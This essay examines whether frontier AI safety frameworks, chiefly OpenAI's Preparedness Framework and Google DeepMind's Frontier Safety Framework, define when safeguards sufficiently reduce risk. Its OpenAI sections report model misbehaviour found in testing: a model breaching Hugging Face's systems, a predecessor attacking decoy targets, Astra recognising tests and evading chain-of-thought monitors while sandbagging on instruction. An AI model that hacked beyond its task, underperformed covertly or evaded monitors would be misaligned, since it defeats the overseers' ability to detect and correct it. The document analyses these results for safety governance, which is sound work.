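# Do frontier safety frameworks say when a risk counts as adequately resolved?

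## What is a frontier safety framework, and what would a rule for "enough" look like?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it will find, reduce and accept severe risks from its most capable models. These policies commonly cover help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that do so much AI research themselves that progress speeds up sharply. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The frameworks go by different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing them voluntarily, but a California law now requires large developers to publish one.

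Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the structure as nested if-then commitments, in which a company applies protections it chose in advance if a model's tested abilities cross a set line. The paper cautions that the real-world effectiveness of these commitments is largely untested and that companies might not keep them under pressure. The commitments also need a second test to determine whether the protections, once in place, have lowered the risk enough for the company to go ahead.

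### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which was consulting with several parties about it in 2023. Anthropic, which credited ARC Evals with originating the approach, published the first policy on 19 September of that year. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic highlighted its commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

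METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave a general account of the idea a week later. A developer with such a policy states what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue "until protective measures improve". METR wanted five things in a good policy: limits on ability, the protections needed, a procedure for testing, a planned response that includes pausing, and a way for others to verify that the company keeps its promises. Part of the appeal was political, because people who thought AI extremely dangerous and people who thought the worry premature could both accept slowing down only if tests found danger. METR did not expect voluntary promises to contain the risk adequately, and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

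Governments took up the idea quickly. Britain encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks by the following summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They would develop and deploy a model further only if they assessed that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. All twelve frameworks in METR's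 count come from signatories. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six other signatories that had published none. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

The Seoul text goes some way towards a rule for "enough", since it ties the decision to residual risk and says it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. But it leaves "adequately" undefined, and the companies do the assessing. They also choose what a threshold refers to, which may be a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting of use. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary on the text, pointed out that a company could comply with every paragraph without settling where the thresholds lie or whether the mitigations suffice. It called these matters "absolutely crucial" but also hard to write commitments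 about.

### From threat model to decision

The frameworks differ a good deal in detail, but a typical one follows a common order.

A frontier safety framework starts with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe. For example, a person with a basic scientific education wants to make a known pathogen, and a chatbot talks them through the laboratory steps they couldn't complete alone. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which an AI system would make that path possible. In this example, the threshold might be "gives significant help to a novice".

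Next, the company evaluates the model. Testers might compare its answers with those of expert biologists, or run a trial in which only some novices have access to the model. They have to try hard to draw out the model's capabilities, because a weak attempt understates what a determined user could extract. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison address this. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the company adds safeguards. Some apply to the deployed product, such as training the model to refuse requests or monitoring what people ask of it. Others protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without any monitoring.

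The last step is deciding whether to release the model, restrict it, or hold it back. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two approaches to this decision. Some developers treat a threshold as a tripwire that leads to "do not release" or "stop development". Others use a ladder, in which each higher level of ability requires a stricter standard of protection. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies usually decide one risk at a time. Ziosi and colleagues found that how individually tolerable risks add up, and whether one intolerable risk should rule out the whole model, are mostly unaddressed or left implicit.

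Capability is a stand-in for risk, and companies chose it for practical reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the options in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Computing power is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A limit on risk itself, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm, relates most directly to what people care about, but there is little historical data from which to estimate it. Capability is more closely tied to harm than computing power is, and easier to estimate than risk. (The Forum also describes outcome thresholds, where a company names a catastrophe and tests whether its model could uniquely enable it.) Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a similar compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Companies would first decide how much risk is too much, use that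 to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

A capability threshold describes what a model could do without safeguards. A company can therefore establish quite precisely that its model has crossed the threshold and still have no measure of how much risk remains once safeguards are running.

### Trigger, sufficiency criterion, exit condition

Three different rules are at work in all this, and people often run them together.

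A *trigger* is the point at which a company needs safeguards, such as "the model scores above 60% on our virology test". A *sufficiency criterion* is the test those safeguards must pass before the company proceeds, such as "skilled attackers get a usable answer in fewer than one attempt in a thousand". An *exit condition* is a rule for ending a pause or dropping a heightened safeguard, such as "training resumes after two outside teams have confirmed the repair".

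A sufficiency criterion can also serve as an exit condition, as when a company pauses because its safeguards failed and resumes once they pass. In other cases the two differ. A company might pause because someone stole its weights, a problem that better filters wouldn't fix. Or it might relax a safeguard because the world has changed, for example because every DNA supplier now screens its orders, even though the model is as capable as before.

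The distinction goes back to the early debate. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its framework, argued that anyone who calls for a pause must have some "resumption condition" in mind and should write it into the policy. One commenter on the essay made up an example: a company stops scaling if its model scores above 20 on one deception test, and starts again only when the model scores below 10 on a different, more conservative test. Few real rules have been that definite, and Hubinger's essay suggests why. He thought testers could already measure what a model is *able* to do, but could not yet reliably measure what it would *try* to do. So for models that might be capable of seizing control, he wanted the policy to leave the safety test explicitly blank until researchers knew how to write one. Another commenter feared that demanding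 concrete numbers before anyone has good ones would push the field towards whatever is easy to measure.

A vague exit condition is easy to miss because it sounds like a commitment. "Until protective measures improve", for example, doesn't specify how much they must improve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the proposals for a coordinated industry pause that circulated in the first half of 2026 did not define what would start the pause, what would lift it or who would adjudicate. The standard for sufficiency can be just as hard to find. According to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the level of risk a company will tolerate is often implicit in its responses, such as restricting access or delaying a release, and is not based on measured evidence of harm.

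### Kinds of sufficiency criterion

A company that wanted to write down what counts as enough could do it in at least eight ways. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of criterion | Example | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | "We release the model only if it answers under 30% of our expert virology questions." | The score, given the questions and access to the model |
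| Required controls | "Two employees approve every copy of the weights, and a filter screens every biology prompt." | Whether the controls exist and run, though not whether they stop anyone |
| Required outcome | "No user can get working help with a pathogen from the released model." | Failures only: one successful attack refutes the claim, and no number of failed attacks proves it |
| Measured test score | "Paid attackers get a usable answer in fewer than 5 of 10,000 attempts." | The result, by repeating the test with the same effort and the same grading |
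| Probability of harm | "The yearly chance that the model contributes to 1,000 deaths is below one in a million." | The assumptions and arithmetic behind the estimate |
| Persuasive argument | "A written case shows convincingly that the remaining risk is low." | The reasoning and evidence, if the company publishes them |
| Comparison with other companies' models | "Our model gives attackers no more help than the best rival model on sale." | Both models side by side, if the company names the rival and the date |
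| Sign-off by a named person | "The chief scientist approves the release in writing." | Who approved, and when |

A capability ceiling uses the same threshold as both the trigger and the sufficiency criterion. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample text for companies behind the leading edge, takes this approach. The developer checks that its models stay below certain test scores, and heavier measures take effect if they do not. A ceiling is a clear rule while models stay below it, but it gives no guidance about a model that exceeds it.

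Beyond that point, the choice is often between requiring specific controls and requiring an outcome. An auditor can quickly check a list of controls, but they may all be in place and still fail together. Requiring an outcome addresses what people actually want. METR's 2023 illustration for biological weapons required that, "with very high reliability", users be unable to get the model's help, and that the developer be confident no malicious actor could steal the weights. Neither requirement has a number attached, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same safeguards meet it.

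A test score fixes that problem, and of the eight kinds it is probably the most useful to an outsider, but it is also open to tampering. METR (2024) observed that once a model reaches a threshold of concern, the sensible first step is often to pause and build a better test, since expensive safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary. The developer then designs the new test under intense pressure to get a particular result. A subtler objection, from the comments on Hubinger's essay, is that tests cover only the problems somebody thought of, and a catastrophe may well come from one that nobody anticipated.

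Engineers in mature safety fields usually state risk limits as probabilities. According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators can set such a figure because aircraft fail in well-understood ways and have failed often enough to count. An AI company that wrote "one in a million" today would mostly be reporting the judgment of the experts it had asked. The number would still be useful, because critics could dispute each assumption behind it.

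Some developers have borrowed the safety case from older hazardous industries because it can combine all of this evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. But whether the argument is convincing depends on who judges it, and a company that both writes and judges its own safety case has not set a standard that outsiders could hold it to.

A comparison with rival models is less objective than it looks because the result depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline rises with each release, every model can pass while the total danger grows. A sign-off rule establishes who is responsible but not what that person should require. Real frameworks mix several of these kinds of rule,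 often within one sentence, and may combine a precise-looking control with an undefined outcome that determines whether the risk is adequately resolved.

### Four questions for any framework

Four questions bring out how much of a rule is really there.

1. What does the company measure?
2. What level passes?
3. Who judges?
4. What happens on failure?

For the level, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a useful standard: a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on the same model. The paper applies this standard to risk thresholds, but it fits safeguards equally well. If the verdict changes with the evaluator, it depends on the answer to the third question when the answer to the second should have settled it.

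Suppose a developer promised, "We will release the model once safeguards have reduced its risks to an acceptable level." This promise gives no unit for measuring risk, and it doesn't specify what level is acceptable or who decides. It does imply what happens if the risks stay above that level, which is that the developer doesn't release the model.

In a second invented rule, an outside laboratory spends 500 hours attacking the safeguards, and fewer than three usable answers count as a pass. The laboratory's verdict is final. If the safeguards fail, the model stays off the market until the laboratory has repeated the full test and they have passed. This rule answers all four questions and includes an exit condition. It could still be a bad rule. Even two usable answers might be too many, or a patient attacker might spend far more than 500 hours, but a critic could say so and propose a different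 number.

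## When does OpenAI count its safeguards as sufficient?

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI promises not to release its most dangerous models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This was still the latest published version in early December 2026. OpenAI explains in some detail how it decides whether safeguards meet that standard, but the text is much less clear about how low the risk has to be.

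### Severe harm and the two thresholds

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger. It reaches Critical when it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger, with "no ready precedent".

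| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering of a biological threat without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a human, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
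| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A High model generally needs sufficient safeguards before release and security controls during development, though in the self-improvement category it needs only the security controls. A Critical model also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It therefore set almost the same rule in all three categories, requiring itself to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

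That instruction sets a weak condition for ending the halt. OpenAI only has to *specify* the standard, which it writes itself. A separate clause requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but this is the same undefined phrase.

### From Safeguards Report to verdict

OpenAI identifies the plausible ways a particular release could lead to severe harm, then picks safeguards against each. For every safeguard, it also chooses a measure of effectiveness and "an efficacy threshold". Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders check the results, but OpenAI gives no values for any safeguard, not even a hypothetical one.

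The findings go into a Safeguards Report. The report should match each route to harm with the safeguards against it, give details of how well they work, assess the residual risk and note any limitations. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient for that release and advises the company's leadership, which decides. Its judgment has four inputs:

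- the model's level of capability
- the severe harms that the threat model connects with that capability
- the safeguards in place and how effective they are
- the baseline risk from other companies' models

OpenAI has no published rule for combining the four factors. A strong filter can presumably make up for a more capable model, but the framework includes no standard for how strong the filter would have to be, so the group has to decide for each release.

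The group can reach one of three conclusions. It can express confidence in the safeguards and recommend deployment, ask for more testing of them, or find them insufficient and recommend better safeguards or different terms of release, such as fewer users. None of these is an outright recommendation against release. OpenAI doesn't define how confident the group must be. It asks the group to keep further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

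Before Version 2, OpenAI reran its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model trained to refuse test questions will look harmless on the test, regardless of what a determined attacker could get out of it. Under Version 2, OpenAI tests each safeguard separately, which is more realistic but no longer produces a score that it can compare directly with the capability threshold.

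### What OpenAI might claim about its safeguards

An appendix to version 2 gives examples of the arguments OpenAI could make for a High model's safeguards. The examples are not a checklist, and OpenAI notes that many of the techniques need more research. The general test for sufficient safeguards is circular, because it requires one or more of the listed claims to "sufficiently" address every plausible known route to severe harm.

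Three of the claims concern malicious users. *Robustness* means that users can't get the dangerous help because the model refuses, even when they try jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals). OpenAI could support this claim with red-teaming, in which testers attack the model and record how often they succeed for a given amount of effort. *Usage monitoring* means that OpenAI catches misuse when the refusals fail. *Trust-based access* means that the people who get the model won't use it for severe harm. Evidence for this might include identity checks and a gradual release during which OpenAI watches closely for abuse.

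The other five concern a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful actions nobody asked for:

- *Lack of autonomous capability:* the model can't carry out the harm by itself. OpenAI would test its ability to complete long tasks without direction.
- *Value alignment:* the model applies human values in unfamiliar settings and shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception or scheming.
- *Instruction alignment:* the model reliably follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the routes to harm.
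- *System oversight:* people and other AI systems detect harmful actions and stop them. Red-teamers could train a deliberately hostile agent to check that the monitors catch it at "a high recall rate", meaning that they miss few of its harmful actions.
- *System architecture:* the model lacks the access it would need, for instance to the internet or to passwords. One proposed test gives the model weaker copies of OpenAI's security controls to break, on the theory that the real controls should hold if it fails.

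For security, OpenAI instead commits to a list of practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication, access limited to what each job requires, and regular outside audits. An auditor could confirm that these practices are in place, but OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers they have to keep out.

### Usage monitoring as a worked example

The monitoring claim shows most clearly what is missing. It applies when the model has already helped with a harmful task. Monitors must then "stop or catch" the user before the misuse reaches "an unacceptable scale of harm", using automated and human enforcement "within an acceptable time frame". To test this claim, someone would have to specify at least the following quantities.

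| Wording | What a tester would need to know | Measure that OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "stop or catch" | The share of dangerous users whom the monitors must find | Red-team tests of precision (how many alarms are right) and recall (how much misuse sets off an alarm) |
| "adversarial users" | How hard it must be for a banned user to return | Red-teamers' success at opening accounts undetected, for given resources |
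| "an unacceptable scale of harm" | A unit of harm and a limit | None |
| "a combination of automated and human detection" | How much flagged activity a person must review | Tests of each review mechanism |
| "an acceptable time frame" | The longest delay between misuse and enforcement | Response targets for human reviewers, and time taken to block a newly discovered jailbreak |

OpenAI publishes no value for any row, and the third row doesn't even have a unit. The definition of severe harm gives a rough upper limit, but it would be odd to call a monitoring system acceptable just because it intervened before thousands of people had died.

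The right values also depend on the danger. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, OpenAI reasons that a biological attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help across many steps, so it worries less about one bad answer getting past one layer of defense. A monitor that took a day to react might still be fast enough for biology but too slow for hacking, because Astra took under 12 hours to turn unknown flaws into a working attack on a hardened operating system. No single time limit would suit both, but OpenAI could publish one for each.

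### The criticism, and the case for judgment

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, praised the new version of the Preparedness Framework (PF) for its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the safeguards sections mostly don't specify the level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". On misuse, it found the proposed directions fine but the level of assurance that would suffice "very unclear". It was harsher about security, arguing that readers can't judge the level of protection from a list of principles.

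OpenAI does not set out its case for judgment in one place. In version 2, it says it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", because a test result means little without knowing how sound the test was. When OpenAI announced that version, it linked the Safeguards Reports to "defense in depth", the practice of layering several imperfect protections. Defense in depth is a reasonable argument against a pass mark for any one layer, since a model that refuses too few dangerous requests may be safe enough behind a good filter. A model with an excellent refusal rate may also be unsafe if the remaining failures are easy to repeat. OpenAI also has a security reason to withhold some details, because a full account of the safeguards would help attackers.

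None of this rules out a number for the whole system, or a provisional one for each layer. OpenAI already uses provisional numbers to measure danger. It treats a score of 31% on a set of 322 virology questions as a sign that a model may have reached High, because an expert at the 80th percentile scores roughly that. (Astra scored about 56%.) For three new biology tests at the Critical level, OpenAI admitted that setting a threshold was "difficult" but set one anyway, drawing on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. These figures inform the Safety Advisory Group's judgment without replacing it. Published efficacy thresholds could work the same way, and they don't seem any harder to choose.

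### What the second framework adds

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework covers a wider range of harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. That dollar threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the older definition of severe harm.

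OpenAI did not change its capability thresholds to match the new definition. It now sorts models into three risk tiers, but for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. A model could in principle pose a risk of 60 deaths, which the new definition covers, and still fall below the level at which OpenAI has always called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI describes the tiers as measurable, but the tables consist of verbal descriptions and examples, and they don't assign safeguards to any tier. Most of the tiers for loss of control are exploratory, and there are no tiers for harmful manipulation.

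OpenAI also promises to include "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept residual risk. Its one example is treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold whenever OpenAI can't rule that out. This precaution makes OpenAI quicker to treat a threshold as crossed, but it doesn't establish how far safeguards should exceed the minimum.

The most useful addition is a requirement that OpenAI document why a model's risks are acceptable and note the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. But OpenAI states no standard that this justification must meet. It won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it defines neither phrase.

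### Astra and the order to halt

OpenAI first faced the Critical rule in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Another of its unreleased models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI tightened its security requirements and paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them, while the rest could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt".

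OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more detail. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure computing environments. Some Astra training and evaluation continued because it already met the new standard. OpenAI was also doing smaller-scale training to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behavior.

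OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to receive that designation, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Parts of Astra's development had stopped for days or weeks, but OpenAI says development as a whole never stopped.

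Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply while the model was only possibly Critical, and it had published requirements for a Critical model by the time it made the designation. It could also argue that the security requirements of 7 August were the standard, so work that met them could continue. But OpenAI had written in May that it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. By that practice, the halt should have begun on 7 August and covered all further development until a full standard existed, including one for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI did not discuss the halt rule in any of the three statements, so it is unclear which interpretation it adopted.

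### What standard did OpenAI write?

Neither the August statements nor *Path to Astra* contains anything called a Critical standard. What OpenAI did write falls into two parts.

Over several weeks, OpenAI drew up security and monitoring requirements for development, which it described on 18 August. Programs that run model-written code need stronger isolation, and one compromised component must not be enough to give access to the internet. Every use of Astra with software tools must be monitored. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run.

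These are the most exact figures in the episode, and they show that OpenAI can quantify an "acceptable time frame". However, they apply to its own research, and they set response times for people without specifying how much harmful activity the monitors may miss.

On 1 September, OpenAI stated two requirements that safeguards must meet for release. They must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also "rapidly detect and contain" misaligned actions that could do significant harm in the real world, as a second layer behind "a very high standard for alignment". Both requirements specify outcomes, and the one on misuse is well aimed because it covers the abilities that make a model Critical. But OpenAI did not quantify "robustly", "rapidly" or "very high".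 It also published the requirements in the same statement as its verdict that Astra had met them, so outsiders could not examine them before learning the result.

### The evidence that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published a summary of Astra's Safeguards Report in the system card and withheld details that might help attackers. The full report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient. For hacking, the company considered three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.

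In OpenAI's main misuse result, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, without the filters that protect the public product, so the result doesn't mean that 8.5% of attacks would succeed in practice. The company also searched for new jailbreaks, using an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one measured part of the search. It found some that got help with developing exploits, and added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

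OpenAI's safeguards also depend partly on restricting access. When OpenAI asked Astra to build working demonstrations of software flaws, which both defenders and attackers do, the standard version completed 2.4% of the requests and the version for vetted security professionals completed 92%. For those professionals, the safety argument depends heavily on OpenAI having vetted the right people and on no one else gaining access to their accounts.

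OpenAI tested for misalignment by planting decoy targets around very hard hacking tasks and checking whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. These are large improvements, but Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of a comparable set of simulated tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

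The evidence on monitoring is weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the fact that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor among the most important facts about the release. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's attempts but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of the production monitor, which also sees the model's actions, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra underperformed covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

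That result doesn't show that Astra misbehaves when nobody has told it to. When OpenAI instructed it to attack the decoy targets, monitors that could see its actions also caught every attack. Even so, the result bears directly on the requirement to "rapidly detect and contain" misaligned actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Astra had abilities that could let it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it succeeds. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that safety experts were uneasy about how little of its thinking the model writes down. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the monitor on the public product may miss misbehavior or intervene only after harm has occurred. For some requests from outside software, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically stop the conversation.

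In its public summary, OpenAI did not give the score at which any of these results would have counted as a failure. It also did not publish an estimate of the residual risk, although a Safeguards Report is supposed to assess it. Readers can only infer the passing score from the models that passed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released as a High model, refused 59% of the cyber jailbreaks. GPT-6 Sol, another High model released later in September, refused 79.8%. Astra passed as a Critical model with 91.5%. The refusal rate is highest for the most dangerous model, but this may reflect how good OpenAI's training was at each point rather than a stricter requirement. The comparison is also rough because the test prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

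### The revision that OpenAI promised

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Astra received its designation and was released to users under the existing framework, version 2. OpenAI had not published a revision by early December, and version 2 still says that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard.

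OpenAI published another account of its practices on 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which follows a model from research through internal use to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported some of its details. OpenAI trains its models in environments cut off from the internet and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got past that barrier. It has also built a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

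## When does Google DeepMind deem residual risk acceptable?

Google has written down more than OpenAI has about how it decides whether residual risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, includes a "Risk Acceptance Determination" with a separate rule for each kind of dangerous ability. This version is dated 17 April 2026 and was still the newest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in July. The rules are fairly exact about when a model needs safeguards, but they don't give the level of risk at which those safeguards are good enough.

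### Critical and Tracked levels

A Critical Capability Level is a capability threshold at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each one by identifying the main foreseeable routes to such harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. Tracked Capability Levels, new in version 3.1, are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

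| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Critical | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| The same weapons, Tracked | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None given |
| Cyber, Critical | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
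| Harmful manipulation, Critical (exploratory) | Substantially changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Machine-learning research, acceleration, Critical | Has already sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Machine-learning research, automation, Critical | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |
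| Stealth and situational awareness, Tracked | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | None given |

Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't quantify severe harm, and it doesn't quantify significant harm either. Two assessors could therefore agree on how much a model helps a would-be poisoner and still disagree about whether it has reached the Critical level or only the Tracked one.

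A different weakness of the acceleration level is that a model reaches it only after AI progress has sped up. To get earlier warning, Google sets alert thresholds slightly below each Critical level. When a model crosses one, Google studies how close the model is to the Critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually consists of more safeguards. If Google finds that the model is still far from the Critical level and its risks remain acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

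### The rule for each branch

If a model reaches none of the capability levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This is a capability ceiling, and it is the only case in which capability tests alone could establish that the risk is acceptable.

Every other branch has a condition on the security of the model's weights. Most uses outside Google, and some inside it, also need deployment safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring.

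| Level reached | When deployment safeguards must bring residual risk to an "acceptable level" | When security must be adequate | Safety case needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | No |
| Misuse, Critical | Before external deployment | For further development and all deployment | Yes |
| Misuse, Tracked | Before external deployment | For further development and all deployment | No |
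| Machine-learning research, Critical | Before external deployment and high-risk internal use | For further development and all deployment | Yes |
| Stealth and situational awareness, Tracked | Before external deployment and high-risk internal use, unless Google finds the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies | For further development and all deployment | No |

High-risk internal use means letting employees use the model for work, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research, that could enable a severe threat.

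The exemptions depend on where Google expects the harm to come from. A terrorist needs access to a model to misuse it, so the misuse rule for deployment safeguards applies only when Google releases the model outside the company. For its own staff, Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient. A misaligned model could do damage from inside the company, so the research and stealth rules also cover high-risk internal use.

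Google never requires deployment safeguards for further development, however capable the model. It could go on training a model that had reached every Critical level, provided it judged the security adequate. OpenAI, by contrast, requires safeguards against severe harm during the development of a Critical model. Google's exemption is easiest to defend for biology, where the danger comes from what a malicious user learns. It is harder to defend for hacking, which a model can do before release, as an OpenAI model did when it breached Hugging Face in 2026. Google would also require no deployment safeguards for internal use of a model that had reached only the Critical cyber level.

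For small releases, such as to a few trusted testers, Google may skip the capability assessment if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even from a model that had reached a critical capability level. This is fairly cautious, since Google has to assume that the model is that capable when it judges the risk.

The stealth branch is more worrying. Under it, Google can accept a model without relying on deployment safeguards if it finds the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. But a model reaches this level because it can work out its circumstances and get around basic oversight. Such a model might also behave well only during tests, so Evan Hubinger's doubts about measuring a model's intentions apply here. Google does plan to assess residual risk for these models periodically, and those assessments may consider Google's defenses as well as the model's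 tendencies.

### How much added risk is acceptable?

Under the central rule on deployment, Google will deem safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the proposed deployment has come down to "an acceptable level". The deployment can't go ahead unless an unnamed "appropriate governance function" makes that finding.

This is a sensible quantity because it isolates what one release would add. But Google gives no acceptable level for any kind of harm, either as a number or as a testable description.

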